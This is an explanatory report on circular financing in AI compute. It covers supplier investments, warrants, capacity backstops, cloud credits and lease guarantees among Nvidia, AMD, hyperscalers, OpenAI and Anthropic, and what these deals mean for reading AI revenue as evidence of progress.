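# Circular Financing in AI Compute and What Revenue Says About AI Progress

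## The companies that buy and sell AI compute

Training and running artificial intelligence takes a lot of computing power, or "compute", and the companies that sell compute have become major investors in the companies that buy it. In September 2025 Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, agreed to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, to help it build data centres. In return, OpenAI committed to fill them with millions of Nvidia chips. Part of Nvidia's investment would therefore return to Nvidia as chip sales, and those sales would look like demand for AI.

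The $100 billion was the maximum under an announced plan, not a payment, and several deals of that autumn later changed, but the general pattern has continued. Noah Smith (2025), in *Should we worry about AI's circular deals?*, divided the objections into two fears. One is that the deals inflate companies' revenue and so mislead investors. The other is that they make the companies financially dependent on one another, so that trouble at one would spread to the rest. The first fear also matters to people who own no shares, because some forecasters treat AI companies' revenue as a sign of how fast the technology is spreading and improving. If suppliers fund part of that revenue, it is weaker evidence than it appears. The European Central Bank wrote in the foreword to its *Financial Stability Review* (2026) that circular financing makes "intrinsic demand hard to gauge".

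### The four layers

It helps to picture the industry as four layers, with goods moving down and money moving up.

Chip designers such as Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom are at the top of the supply chain. The main AI product of Nvidia and AMD is the graphics processing unit (GPU), a chip that performs many calculations at once. Broadcom instead helps companies such as Google design their own AI chips. Below them, cloud companies and data-centre owners buy chips, install them and rent out the computing. The largest, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, are called hyperscalers. Smaller companies such as CoreWeave, called neoclouds, rent out GPU computing almost exclusively and usually borrow to buy the chips. The trade publication Capacity places neoclouds at the centre of circular financing. Many data centres belong to neither group, as a developer may borrow to construct the building and lease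 it to a hyperscaler on a long contract.

The third layer is the AI labs, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent compute to train new models and to run existing ones for users. The bottom layer is the end customers, the people and organisations that pay the labs subscriptions or usage fees. The labs pay clouds, and clouds pay chip designers, builders and electricity companies.

Other people divide the industry into different layers. Smith uses three and leaves the end customers implicit. *Circular relationships among AI firms* (Frost, Kansal and colleagues, 2026) is a paper by economists writing for the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), a bank owned by the world's central banks. It sorts 1,246 firms into five layers: compute, infrastructure, data tools, models and applications. Companies in the applications layer add a link between the lab and the end customer. For example, a company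 that builds a legal assistant on top of a lab's model pays the lab and charges lawyers.

Some companies also operate in several layers. Google designs chips, runs a cloud, trains models and sells them to the public. *Global giants in the AI supply chain* (2026), an earlier BIS bulletin, found that many of the largest AI firms, especially American and Chinese ones, spread into more layers as they grow. This makes industry totals harder to interpret, because a company does not report payments between its own divisions as revenue.

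### One dollar, counted several times

Revenue is what a company earns from selling goods or services over some period, before subtracting its costs. Suppose an end customer pays a lab $1.00. The lab spends 60 cents on compute from a cloud provider, which spends 30 cents of that on chips. The lab, the cloud provider and the chipmaker then report revenue of $1.00, 60 cents and 30 cents. That adds up to $1.90, although only $1.00 came from the end customer.

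Nothing is wrong with this, just as nothing is wrong when a farmer, a miller and a baker all report revenue from the same loaf of bread. National statisticians avoid counting the loaf three times by adding up only what each business earns beyond what it pays its suppliers. The same method here gives 40 cents for the lab, 30 for the cloud and 30 for the chip designer, or one dollar in total. Adding up their reported revenues instead would overstate the size of the AI market.

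Now suppose the chip designer also buys 40 cents' worth of shares in the lab, and the lab spends all of that money on compute. The cloud again passes on half of what it receives.

| | No supplier investment | Chip designer invests 40 cents in the lab |
|---|---|---|
| Lab's revenue (all from the end customer) | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| Cloud's revenue | $0.60 | $1.00 |
| Chip designer's revenue | $0.30 | $0.50 |
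| Sum of the three | $1.90 | $2.50 |

The end customer has paid no more than before. The 40 cents does not appear in the lab's revenue, because selling shares is not selling a product, but it becomes ordinary revenue for the cloud when the lab spends it there. The chip designer has paid out 40 cents, received 20 cents of it back as extra sales, and holds the shares. Its supplier-funded share, the fraction of its revenue that customers paid with money it provided or made possible, is 20 cents out of 50, or 40%. The cloud invested nothing, so its supplier-funded share is zero, yet 40 cents of its dollar originally came from the chip designer. Checking only whether the cloud had invested in its customer would miss this.

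Timing inflates the revenue figures further, because a cloud buys chips before it rents them out. If it pays $3 for chips that it hopes to rent for $1 a year over five years, the chip designer's revenue in the first year is $3 and the cloud's is at most $1. The chip designer's first-year sales therefore depend on the cloud's guess about rental income over the next four years.

### Vendor financing and circular financing

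In vendor financing, a seller lends to, invests in or guarantees a customer, who uses the support to buy the seller's products. The practice is old, and carmakers use it when they lend to car buyers. Circular financing is vendor financing in which the seller also holds or receives a stake in the customer, so money and risk return to the seller.

The Federal Reserve described the AI version in its *Financial Stability Report* of November 2026, and 樊 (2026) translated the passage in *美联储重磅报告*. GPU makers often guarantee the residual value of GPUs used as loan collateral, which helps computing companies and language model developers buy them. If the chips turn out to be worth less than an agreed minimum, the guarantor covers the shortfall. Hyperscalers and GPU designers usually take equity stakes alongside this debt, and the Fed calls the combination "circular financing". It adds that these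 companies may be far more exposed to a downturn than the liabilities on their balance sheets suggest. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Fed's first close look at AI buildout finds $3 trillion of commitments*, such arrangements let companies with strong credit support projects with weaker credit without an immediate effect on their own balance sheets.

The suppliers involved include chip designers and, according to the BIS, hyperscalers that take stakes in labs, which then commit to buying computing from them for years (Quartz, 2026).

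A supplier that only lends to a customer can earn no more than interest and may lose the loan. Owning shares lets it gain when investors value the customer more highly, and the compute it supplies may help raise that valuation. If the customer fails, the supplier loses both its investment and a buyer.

This is different from "round-tripping", a kind of fraud that Smith illustrates with two startups that secretly agree to buy advertising space on each other's websites. Both report more revenue but neither makes a profit, and an investor who looks only at revenue may fund them both. The secrecy makes it illegal. In a typical AI deal, the companies announce the arrangement, the chips exist, and the customer runs models on them. The supplier may also have good reasons to provide the money. Frost and colleagues point to the literature on trade credit, in which a supplier can judge a customer better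 than an outside lender can because it sees how heavily the customer uses its products and how quickly the customer is growing.

A legal sale may still be weak evidence of demand. Smith notes that something a little like round-tripping can happen legally and by accident, and he quotes the economist Paul Krugman's worry that some apparent sales revenue is the same money circulating among AI companies. According to Quartz, the BIS found that companies often disclose the terms of these deals poorly, and it warned that borrowers might pledge the same asset more than once.

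In ordinary strategic investment, one company buys a stake in another for the financial return or to get close to its technology, and neither buys from the other. Frost and colleagues tried to measure how often investment and trade overlap. They examined 972 investment relationships between AI firms from 2021 to 2025, and called a relationship circular if one firm also supplied the other at any point in those years. By that test, 16.1% of the deals were circular, but they made up 46.4% of the value. The rest looked like ordinary investment and were several times smaller on average.

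The 46.4% figure is better evidence that the industry's largest investments tend to follow its trading relationships than of how much purchasing suppliers have paid for. It includes the full value of a funding round if even one AI investor in it also traded with the target. If a chip designer puts $1 billion into a $10 billion round and pension funds supply the rest, all $10 billion counts as circular. The definition is also wider than the one above, covering customers that finance their suppliers and pairs of firms that sell to each other. For example, CoreWeave rents out Nvidia chips, and in 2025 Nvidia agreed to buy $6.3 billion of CoreWeave's cloud services. The most common pattern, at 64%, was an investor supplying the company it invested in.

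### Run rate, backlog and capital expenditure

News about AI companies mixes revenue with three other numbers, and they can be many times apart.

A run rate is recent revenue scaled up to a year, for example one month's revenue times twelve. If a lab's revenue grows by 10% a month and reaches $1 billion in December, its run rate is $12 billion, but it earned only about $7.5 billion over the calendar year. It would earn about $23.5 billion the next year if that growth continued, or $12 billion if growth stopped. A run rate describes current revenue fairly but is a poor substitute for either year's total, and the gap is wider for companies that grow faster.

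Contracted backlog is the value of what customers have signed up to buy and the supplier has not yet delivered. In 2025 OpenAI confirmed a $300 billion deal with Oracle for data centres in the United States. Oracle can count that money as revenue only as it supplies the capacity. Some backlog consists of take-or-pay contracts, under which the buyer pays for agreed capacity whether or not it uses it. These are firmer commitments, but they still depend on the buyer's ability to pay, and a buyer that plans to pay with money it has not yet raised is a different risk from one that pays out of profits. Tom's Hardware's *AI sector wipeout risks global financial contagion, IMF report warns*, which covers an International Monetary Fund report from October 2026, gave figures of 14 deals, $650 billion of loans and $1.4 trillion of circular orders (not deliveries). That is a little over two dollars of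 orders for each dollar lent.

Capital expenditure is spending on things that last for years, such as buildings and chips. One layer's capital expenditure is often the revenue of the layer above. Chicago Booth's *Money turning into pixels* (2026) reports that the big hyperscalers' capital expenditure was about $380 billion in 2025 and forecasts roughly double that in 2026. At that pace, the spending would exceed the cash their businesses generate. They have borrowed to keep up. They issued about $120 billion of corporate bonds in 2025, compared with an average of about $28 billion a year from 2020 to 2024, and issued more in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. This spending reflects the demand hyperscalers expect from customers, and they could be wrong.

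### What revenue might measure

It is reasonable to judge AI progress from revenue, because people who spend their own money have a motive to check that a product is useful, and they check it on tasks that no test designer thought of. Test scores are easier to game. A developer can train a model on questions that resemble the test, but it is harder to get a business to keep renewing a subscription to software that does not do the job. This argument assumes that customers spend their own money, so it is weaker when suppliers finance the purchases.

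It also matters what the revenue is supposed to measure. Three candidates often run together: adoption, capability and demand for compute.

Adoption is how many people and organisations use AI, and how much they use it. The closest financial measure is end-customer revenue, which is what these users pay for AI, excluding payments between AI companies. But revenue also depends on price. If a lab halves its price and usage rises by half, its revenue falls by a quarter even though adoption has grown.

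Revenue is more loosely linked to capability, meaning what the models can do. A model that can handle a new kind of work may attract new customers or justify a higher price. But if rivals match it within months, prices fall and customers get most of the benefit. Revenue from an unchanged model can also rise for a year while businesses work out how to use it.

Demand for compute shows up in the revenue of clouds and chip designers. It includes the compute that labs use for training and research, which no end customer has yet paid for, and the capacity that clouds build in the hope of future tenants. Supplier money adds directly to this demand. In the worked example, the chip designer's investment raised its own revenue and the cloud's, but not the lab's.

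Circular financing can also inflate revenue from end customers, because a lab with plenty of investors' money can sell below cost. If it spends $1.50 to serve a customer who pays $1.00, its investors cover the other 50 cents, and some of those investors may be its suppliers. The dollar looks like genuine demand in the lab's accounts, even if the customer would have refused to pay $1.50.

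## How suppliers pay for their customers' purchases

A supplier can support a customer most directly by buying shares in it. Suppliers of AI compute also give customers warrants to buy the supplier's shares, promise to buy computing that customers cannot sell, and let customers use computing on credit. The supplier's risk depends on the form of support. For example, a supplier that pays only once a data centre opens loses less if the customer collapses during construction than one that paid in advance.

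### Nvidia's shares in OpenAI

On 22 September 2025 Nvidia (2025) announced a letter of intent with OpenAI, which set out what the two companies planned to agree in a later binding contract. OpenAI would deploy at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems. The industry measures data centres by the electric power they draw, and one gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor. Nvidia planned to pay for its stake in stages, putting in more money as each gigawatt came into use, to a maximum of $100 billion. The companies expected to deploy the first gigawatt in the second half of 2026.

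Nvidia would therefore make a payment for each new gigawatt, of $10 billion if it spread the money evenly. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, had told analysts in August 2025 that a one-gigawatt data centre cost $50 billion to $60 billion, of which about $35 billion went to Nvidia. On those figures, Nvidia's payment would have equalled a little under 30% of what it received for its own products, and OpenAI and its partners would have had to find the remaining $40 billion to $50 billion per gigawatt. Paying in steps protected Nvidia, because it would owe nothing for a gigawatt that nobody built, but Nvidia would still have more money at risk in OpenAI as OpenAI took more chips.

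Nvidia soon described the plan as tentative. In a quarterly filing that November, it told investors there was "no assurance" that it would reach a definitive agreement (quoted in Newsio, 2025). On 2 December its finance chief, Colette Kress, said the partnership was still at the letter-of-intent stage (Fortune, 2025). By 1 February 2026 Huang was telling reporters in Taipei that the $100 billion was "never a commitment" and that Nvidia would consider OpenAI's funding rounds one at a time (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Investment Wasn’t ‘a Commitment,’ Nvidia’s Huang Says*, 2026).

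Nvidia ended up investing $30 billion, alongside Amazon and SoftBank, in a general funding round that closed in March 2026. Huang said that month that the full $100 billion investment would probably not happen, because OpenAI was preparing to go public. OpenAI said it would use 5 gigawatts of Nvidia-based capacity, so the investment still came with a purchase, but Nvidia was no longer paying out money for each gigawatt. Any total of circular deals that still includes the $100 billion is too high because the companies dropped that plan.

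If OpenAI failed, Nvidia would probably lose most of its $30 billion investment, since shareholders get paid after lenders, landlords and suppliers. It would keep the money for chips it had already sold. Cloud companies buy most of the chips that OpenAI uses, so they would be left with the hardware but without OpenAI as a customer. Nvidia would later lose sales when those companies cut their orders. James Kisner, an analyst at Water Tower Research, calls Nvidia "double exposed" for this reason.

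OpenAI is one of many such holdings. Nvidia spent $58.1 billion on other companies' shares in the nine months to 25 October 2026, up from $4.95 billion in the same months of 2025 (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Nvidia poured $58.1 billion into AI companies’ stock in 9 months*). The 2026 total was almost as much as the $61.2 billion it spent buying back its own shares. These figures are payments, so they are more reliable than any total based on announcements.

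### The clouds that own part of Anthropic

A chip designer that invests in a lab usually gets its money back through a cloud company, while a cloud company that invests in a lab gets its money back directly because the lab is its customer. Anthropic, for example, rents computing from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and all three have agreed to invest in it.

Amazon announced an investment of up to $4 billion in Anthropic in September 2023 and another $4 billion in November 2024, and received notes that convert into Anthropic shares. Anthropic made Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, its main cloud provider and agreed to train models on Trainium, Amazon's own AI chip. The companies did not publish how much Anthropic had to spend. In April 2026, they announced that Anthropic would spend more than $100 billion on AWS over ten years. Amazon invested a further $5 billion and offered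 up to $20 billion more if Anthropic reached certain commercial milestones.

Google had invested more than $3 billion in Anthropic by early 2025. That October it agreed to supply Anthropic with up to a million of its AI chips, called TPUs, in a deal the companies valued at tens of billions of dollars. In April 2026 it invested another $10 billion and promised up to $30 billion more if Anthropic met performance targets.

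In November 2025, Anthropic committed to buy $30 billion of computing on Nvidia systems from Azure, Microsoft's cloud. As part of the same agreement, Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and Nvidia up to $10 billion.

| Deal | Supplier's investment | Lab's commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Anthropic, November 2025 | Up to $5 billion | $30 billion of Azure computing |
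| Nvidia and Anthropic, November 2025 | Up to $10 billion | Up to 1 gigawatt of Nvidia systems, rented through clouds |
| Amazon and OpenAI, February 2026 | $15 billion, then up to $35 billion on conditions | $100 billion more on AWS over eight years |
| Amazon and Anthropic, April 2026 | $5 billion, then up to $20 billion on milestones | More than $100 billion on AWS over ten years |
| Google and Anthropic, April 2026 | $10 billion, then up to $30 billion on targets | 5 gigawatts over five years, no price published |

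When the investment and the purchase commitment both have a dollar figure, the supplier's maximum investment is between a sixth and a half of the commitment. The lab has to get the rest from customers, other investors or lenders. But the supplier's share can be larger in the early years. If Anthropic spent $100 billion with Amazon evenly over ten years, it would pay $10 billion in the first year, and the $5 billion that Amazon invested at the start would cover half of that.

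In the three-party deal, Microsoft and Nvidia could together invest $15 billion in Anthropic, half the value of the Azure contract. But Anthropic pays the full $30 billion to Microsoft, and Nvidia gets only what Microsoft spends on Nvidia chips to serve the contract. Nvidia's investment could therefore raise Microsoft's cloud revenue by more than it raises Nvidia's own sales.

If a lab fails, a cloud company could lose the value of its shares and also be left with empty data centres, because it has to build them before it can collect rent. GPU capacity is easier to rent to someone else than capacity built on a cloud company's own chips, because fewer customers have written software for those chips. Amazon and Google therefore depend more on their labs than Microsoft does on Anthropic, even before counting the size of their stakes.

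### AMD's warrant for OpenAI

AMD, Nvidia's main rival in GPUs, supported OpenAI with stock instead of cash. In October 2025, OpenAI agreed to deploy 6 gigawatts of AMD's GPUs, starting with one gigawatt in the second half of 2026, and AMD gave OpenAI a warrant to buy up to 160 million AMD shares at one cent each.

OpenAI's right to these shares vests, or takes effect, in stages called "tranches", according to AMD's filing with the US securities regulator. The first tranche vests when AMD has delivered the first gigawatt, and later ones vest as purchases grow towards 6 gigawatts. AMD's share price must also reach a series of rising targets, the last of which is $600, and OpenAI must meet technical and commercial milestones for using the chips at scale. The warrant expires in October 2030.

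Suppose AMD's shares trade at $300 when a tranche of 10 million vests. OpenAI pays $100,000 and receives shares worth $3 billion, which it can sell to pay for more chips. In effect, AMD gives OpenAI a discount on chips and pays for it in shares. AMD's existing shareholders bear the cost, because each then owns a smaller fraction of the company. If the whole warrant vested, OpenAI would own about 9% of AMD, and at $600 a share its holding would be worth $96 billion. The same number of shares was worth about $26 billion at AMD's price just before the announcement.

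AMD's risk is smaller than Nvidia's. If OpenAI fails before it takes delivery, AMD loses the orders but never has to issue the shares. The drawback is for OpenAI, because the warrant provides no cash for the first gigawatt and may provide none later if AMD's shares fall. The warrant is worth most when investors are optimistic and AI companies can already raise money easily. The announcement of the order also raised AMD's share price by about 24% in a day, which raised the warrant's value.

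AMD takes no stake in OpenAI, so this is vendor financing but not circular financing in the strict sense, although journalists usually list it with the circular deals. AMD seems to use warrants mainly to win large orders away from Nvidia, not to support weak customers. In February 2026 it gave a warrant of the same size to Meta, which also ordered 6 gigawatts and was profitable enough to pay without help. A warrant for such a customer is closer to a price cut than to financing.

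### Nvidia's promise to buy CoreWeave's unsold capacity

In September 2025, Nvidia agreed to buy any capacity that CoreWeave, the largest neocloud, had not sold to others, until April 2032. The agreement partly addresses lenders' concern that CoreWeave may not find enough customers. CoreWeave reported in a filing that the order had an initial value of $6.3 billion.

Under this clause, Nvidia promises to rent whatever capacity CoreWeave cannot rent to others, and it pays nothing if CoreWeave rents out everything. The promise makes it easier for CoreWeave to borrow and buy Nvidia's chips. CoreWeave is most likely to have unsold capacity when demand for AI compute is weak, which is also when Nvidia's chip sales would be falling, so Nvidia would take both losses at once. Nvidia would get computing for its money, and it needs some for its own research, but it would be paying an agreed price in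 a market with too much capacity.

The promise helps only while CoreWeave can keep its data centres running. If CoreWeave went bankrupt and could not supply the computing, Nvidia would have nothing to buy, and lenders would have to rely on the chips. Suppliers also protect lenders more directly by guaranteeing a customer's rent or debt.

Nvidia also owns shares in CoreWeave. Its stake was worth $3.3 billion in November 2025, according to Fortune (2025), and it bought another $2 billion of shares in January 2026. The next month, Nvidia said the collaboration aimed for more than 5 gigawatts of data centres by 2030. Nvidia therefore sells CoreWeave its main product, owns part of the company, and stands ready to buy from it. Treating these relationships as independent when assessing CoreWeave's business would overstate how many outsiders have confidence in it.

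Similar arrangements have multiplied. Osmonbekov reports that Kress told analysts in November 2026 that Nvidia's future commitments to neoclouds came to $32 billion. That is about five times the original CoreWeave order. Some of this is for capacity that Nvidia rents for its own use, so the total includes more than support for neoclouds.

### Cloud credits and longer payment terms

A cloud credit lets its holder use a set amount of a cloud company's computing without paying cash. Large cloud companies give credits to thousands of startups, hoping that a startup that builds its product on one cloud will stay and pay later. Ordinary startups get small amounts, usually up to a few hundred thousand dollars.

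Cloud providers can also invest in a lab partly with credits instead of cash. Semafor, a news outlet, reported in November 2023 that a large part of Microsoft's $10 billion for OpenAI came as cloud computing and that OpenAI had received only a fraction of the total by then. In such a deal, the provider exchanges computing for shares. It bears the cost as the lab uses the computing, and that cost depends on how much spare capacity it has. Suppose $100 of credits at list price costs $40 to provide. A provider with idle machines gets $100 of shares for $40. If its machines are full, it has to turn away a customer who would have paid $100, so the shares cost it the full $100.

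If a lab fails before using all its credits, the cloud company loses less than if it had given the lab cash. Credits are also the purest case of a supplier paying for its own sale, because the lab cannot spend them anywhere else. Cash comes close to this when a contract restricts its use. In a January 2025 report on partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers, US Federal Trade Commission staff found that some developers had to spend a large part of a cloud company's investment on that company's services.

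Trade credit, the time suppliers give customers to pay, has grown too. Tunguz (2026), a venture investor, calculated from Nvidia's results for the quarter to July 2026 that its customers were taking 60 days to pay on average, up from 45, and owed it $63 billion. Nvidia sold a little over $1 billion a day that quarter, so the extra 15 days amount to about $16 billion of additional lending. Nvidia receives no shares or interest for waiting. If a buyer fails before paying, Nvidia's claim ranks with those of other unpaid suppliers, ahead of shareholders. The average can also rise for other reasons, such as a large delivery late in the quarter, so one quarter's figure is weak evidence of a policy of giving customers longer to pay.

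### What the IMF counted

The widest published count of these deals comes from the International Monetary Fund (IMF). *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks* (Vamvakidis and Wu, 2026), which summarises the IMF's October 2026 stability report, describes a review of 14 transactions since 2023. They involved about $300 billion of equity investment and $650 billion of debt in exchange for $1.4 trillion of future revenue commitments. *IMF says $1.4tn in circular AI deals could deepen a market correction* (Stan, 2026) adds that the IMF used publicly disclosed deals, in which hyperscalers were the leading investors and the recipients were financially weaker AI companies. A handful of those recipients account for most of both the financing and the promised revenue.

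The IMF is concerned that if a customer gets into trouble, the supplier will expect less revenue from it, and both the supplier's shares in the customer and the debt in the deal will lose value. Jason Wu, an IMF official who co-wrote the summary, called this a "triple whammy" at a press briefing. The IMF has become more worried during 2026. In April it had judged that a slowdown in AI investment would hurt companies that rely on circular financing but have only a modest effect on financial stability.

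A month after the October report, IMF head Kristalina Georgieva gave a different total of just over $1 trillion, about two-thirds of it debt (EconoTimes, *IMF Chief Warns AI Financing Loop Tops $1 Trillion, Risks Growth*, 2026). That is close to the $950 billion of equity and debt in the October count, so it probably measures the financing and isn't an update of the $1.4 trillion, which measures the sales that the financing is meant to support.

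Equity and debt together equal 68% of the revenue commitments, and equity alone equals 21%, but neither figure is the supplier-funded share of any company's revenue.

The debt need not come from suppliers, since a neocloud can borrow from banks and bond investors to buy chips. The chip designer then provides no financing unless it guarantees the loan or otherwise makes it possible. Stan reports that the companies receiving the investment owe about $320 billion of the $650 billion, so other borrowers owe roughly half. Some of the equity may also come from ordinary investors, because "led" does not mean that suppliers provided all of it.

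Timing matters as much, because the investment arrives in the first years of a deal while the revenue commitments run for up to ten years. For example, a lab might receive $10 billion from its cloud provider, borrow $20 billion from banks and sign a five-year contract for $50 billion of computing. Its total financing equals 60% of the contract. If the lab spends the provider's money first and buys $10 billion of computing in the first year, the provider has funded all of that year's sales but only 20% of the whole contract. If the lab instead spends the provider's money on salaries and pays for computing out of its own revenue, the provider has arguably funded none of the sales, although the lab might not have been able to do both without the investment.

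A lab can also take money from one supplier and spend it with another. For example, OpenAI can use Nvidia's $30 billion to pay Amazon, and no record shows which dollars went where. The revenue commitments include both cloud services and chip orders, so they can count a lab's spending twice, once as cloud services and again as the chips the cloud provider buys to serve the lab.

A count of equity and debt can also understate supplier support, because it misses support that involves neither, such as AMD's warrant, cloud credits and Nvidia's promise to CoreWeave, as well as any deals the companies kept private. Using announced maximums can inflate the count. For example, a count made in October 2025 might have included Nvidia's OpenAI investment at $100 billion. Calculating the supplier-funded share of revenue requires knowing how much a supplier actually paid or guaranteed, how much of that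 money came back to it in a given year, and how much revenue it reported that year. The IMF's figures are better suited to estimating how much expected revenue depends on a few weak companies.

### Why a supplier would invest

Suppliers have good commercial reasons to finance their customers' purchases. The most important may be that they have capital their customers lack. Labs and neoclouds have to pay for computing well before their own customers pay them, and many banks do not want to lend to a young company that loses money. Nvidia, by contrast, reported net income of $65.3 billion for the three months to October 2026. If it believes that a customer will eventually earn enough to pay, it can make money by advancing funds that others will not.

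Kress has presented some of Nvidia's spending as help for its suppliers. Osmonbekov quotes her saying that they "are working feverishly to build more" and may need help with capital. Investing in suppliers lets Nvidia make more chips without giving anyone the money to buy them, so it should not count as circular financing, though it is part of the same $58.1 billion. Kress says Nvidia is also willing to help some customers finance data centres, but only after closely studying the customer and its plans.

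Suppliers also want to be sure of a buyer. A data centre takes years to plan and build, and chips lose value as better ones appear, so a cloud company takes a large risk if it builds without a tenant. A ten-year contract with a lab lowers that risk, so the cloud company may invest in the lab to get one. The lab also benefits, because computing is scarce and the contract reserves a supply. In Nvidia's *Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), managers said that growing compute spending by labs such as Anthropic, Mistral and OpenAI was helping to drive the company's growth. Nvidia's investments help those labs keep growing.

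Competition between chips is a third motive, and it explains some deals better than a shortage of capital does. Google and Amazon want labs to use their TPUs and Trainium chips so that the two companies need to buy fewer chips from Nvidia. Anthropic used both heavily, and in its November 2025 results Nvidia highlighted that Anthropic would run on Nvidia infrastructure for the first time. Switching is costly for a lab that writes its software for one family of chips, so an early stake can bring in orders for years. AMD started well behind, and having OpenAI as a customer may also persuade others that its chips can handle the largest models.

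A supplier could also pursue the last two aims by cutting its prices, but other customers tend to ask for any discount that one large customer gets. An investment helps only the chosen customer and may also earn a return. So far the return has been modest next to the sums involved. Nvidia's net gains on shares were $1.8 billion in the quarter to October 2026, after a $1 billion loss on stakes that are not publicly traded.

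### The objection that it buys its own demand

Kisner thinks Nvidia can afford its investments, but he summarizes the cynical view of them as "these guys are just generating their own demand". He adds that the stock market has rewarded Nvidia for making them, which gives it a reason to continue whether or not each one is sound.

Nvidia's revenue was about $294 billion over the nine months in which it spent $58.1 billion on shares, according to Nvidia's (2026) filing for the quarter to April and its results for the next two quarters. The share purchases therefore equaled about a fifth of revenue. This overstates how much revenue the purchases paid for, in that some of the money went to Nvidia's own suppliers and labs spend a good part of theirs on other things. But it could also be an underestimate, because a neocloud can usually borrow several times what new shareholders invest and spend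 that on chips too.

Nvidia can reasonably reply that it cannot make enough chips to meet demand. According to Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), customers' forecasts in August 2026 pointed to faster growth over the next year than the roughly 70% Nvidia expected to deliver, and every cloud it served was using its chips at full capacity. If so, other customers would have bought any chips that OpenAI did not, and Nvidia's investments would affect who gets the chips but hardly change how many it sells.

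I find this convincing about the number of chips, at least while the shortage lasts, but it is weaker evidence about demand. The customers' forecasts include the plans of labs and neoclouds that rely on suppliers' money, so part of the demand exists because of that money. This extra demand helps Nvidia keep its prices up, and its gross margin, the fraction of revenue left after the direct cost of making the products, has stayed near 75%. Chips can also be fully used without paying customers, because a lab can keep them busy by training a model on investors' money.

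The dependence is likely to be greatest among buyers other than hyperscalers, since hyperscalers can mostly pay for chips out of their own profits and borrowing. According to Tunguz's figures, Nvidia's sales to these other buyers grew by 25% in the quarter to July 2026 compared with the previous quarter, while its sales to hyperscalers grew by 13%. The other buyers include the neoclouds that receive Nvidia's investments, capacity commitments and guarantees, as well as companies and governments that receive none of these, and Nvidia's total for the group combines them.

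## Lease guarantees and commitments not recorded as debt

A supplier that guarantees a customer's lease pays nothing at first, and pays later only if the customer defaults. Guarantees matter because developers usually build data centres with borrowed money and repay the loan from the tenant's rent, so lenders want to know whether the tenant will still be paying in fifteen years. OpenAI loses money and lacks the investment-grade credit rating that many cautious lenders require. If a company as profitable as Nvidia promises to cover much of the loss if OpenAI stops paying, lenders can rely on Nvidia's credit instead.

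Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer needs to borrow $10 billion. Lenders want 9% interest if they have only a lab's promise to pay rent, but 6% if a financially strong company guarantees the rent. The guarantee saves the developer $300 million a year in interest, which it can pass on as lower rent. The guarantor pays nothing up front, and nothing later if the lab survives. In practice the effect can be larger, because some lenders would refuse the loan at any interest rate without the guarantee.

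### Why the promises seldom appear as debt

Under American accounting rules, a company records a loan as debt at once, but it generally records a promise to pay if something goes wrong only when payment becomes probable and it can estimate the amount. Until then, it describes the promise in the notes to its accounts. Meta, for example, has guaranteed the value of a data-centre campus in Louisiana that it will use. It told investors that payments under this guarantee "are not probable" and that it had therefore recorded no liability.

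Accounting rules treat some guarantees as credit derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on whether someone else defaults. The guarantor then records the fair value, roughly what it would have to pay another company to take over the promise. If there is a 2% chance of paying $1 billion, the fair value is about $20 million. Nvidia treated its early lease guarantees this way and described their fair value as immaterial. Under either method, the recorded amount stays near zero while the customer is financially healthy and can jump when the customer gets into trouble.

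Leases and purchase contracts, by contrast, stay off the balance sheet because the buyer has not yet received anything. A tenant records a lease as a liability when the landlord hands over the building. A cloud company that signs a lease in 2026 for a data centre opening in 2029 does not record the rent as a liability until then, even if it cannot cancel. According to Fortune (2026), future payments on such leases at Alphabet, Google's parent company, rose from $23.9 billion in one quarterly report to $42.6 billion in the next. Moody's, a credit-rating agency, counted $662 billion of commitments like these at Meta, Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and Alphabet.

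### Nvidia's guarantee in Ohio

The largest guarantee any supplier has disclosed is Nvidia's for a campus in Pike County, Ohio, announced on 17 August 2026 (Nvidia, 2026). SB Energy, a developer owned by the Japanese group SoftBank, will build, own and operate the data centres and lease them to an OpenAI affiliate for 20 years. The campus should eventually hold 8 gigawatts of computing equipment. Nvidia has guaranteed the first 4.25 gigawatts and can choose to support the remaining 3.75.

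Nvidia signed several guarantees for the site, and its total payments under them are capped at $105 billion. It attached the contract to its report for the quarter to July 2026, with the tenant's name blacked out, according to The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA Discloses $105 Billion Liability Cap*. Nvidia owes nothing yet because each guarantee takes effect only when a building opens and its lease begins. SB Energy expects to open the first 800 megawatts in 2028.

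The contract is a residual value guarantee, like those that chip makers give on GPUs, but for buildings. The Next Web's *Nvidia is not backing OpenAI's rent. It is backing the buildings* compares it to the guarantee behind a car lease. The Ohio promise is wider, though. Nvidia wrote in *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence*, its post explaining the deal, that its support includes "defined portions of lease and power payments" as well as a residual value commitment. The guaranteed minimum value is calculated from data-centre, power and transmission costs, so Nvidia also backs part of the cost of supplying the site with electricity.

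State of AI's *Nvidia Just Guaranteed $105 Billion of OpenAI's Rent* (2026) goes through the terms that Nvidia filed with the securities regulator. After a default, they work as follows:

1. OpenAI becomes insolvent and defaults on a lease, or it misses payments and does not make them up.
2. Nvidia chooses a remedy. It can take over the lease, have the landlord look for another tenant, start a sale, let the lease end, or postpone the choice for up to a year while it covers certain project costs.
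3. The landlord works out how much it can recover from a new lease or a sale.
4. Nvidia pays the difference between that amount and the guaranteed minimum value, up to the cap.
5. OpenAI owes Nvidia everything that Nvidia paid.

Nvidia has not published the minimum values, so this example uses invented numbers. Suppose one group of buildings has a guaranteed minimum value of $10 billion when OpenAI defaults, and creditors like Nvidia eventually recover 20 cents on the dollar in OpenAI's bankruptcy.

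| Invented example | Landlord finds a new tenant at a lower rent | Landlord sells the buildings cheaply |
|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed minimum value | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| Value the landlord recovers | $7 billion | $4 billion |
| Nvidia pays the landlord | $3 billion | $6 billion |
| Nvidia gets back from OpenAI | $0.6 billion | $1.2 billion |
| Nvidia's final loss | $2.4 billion | $4.8 billion |

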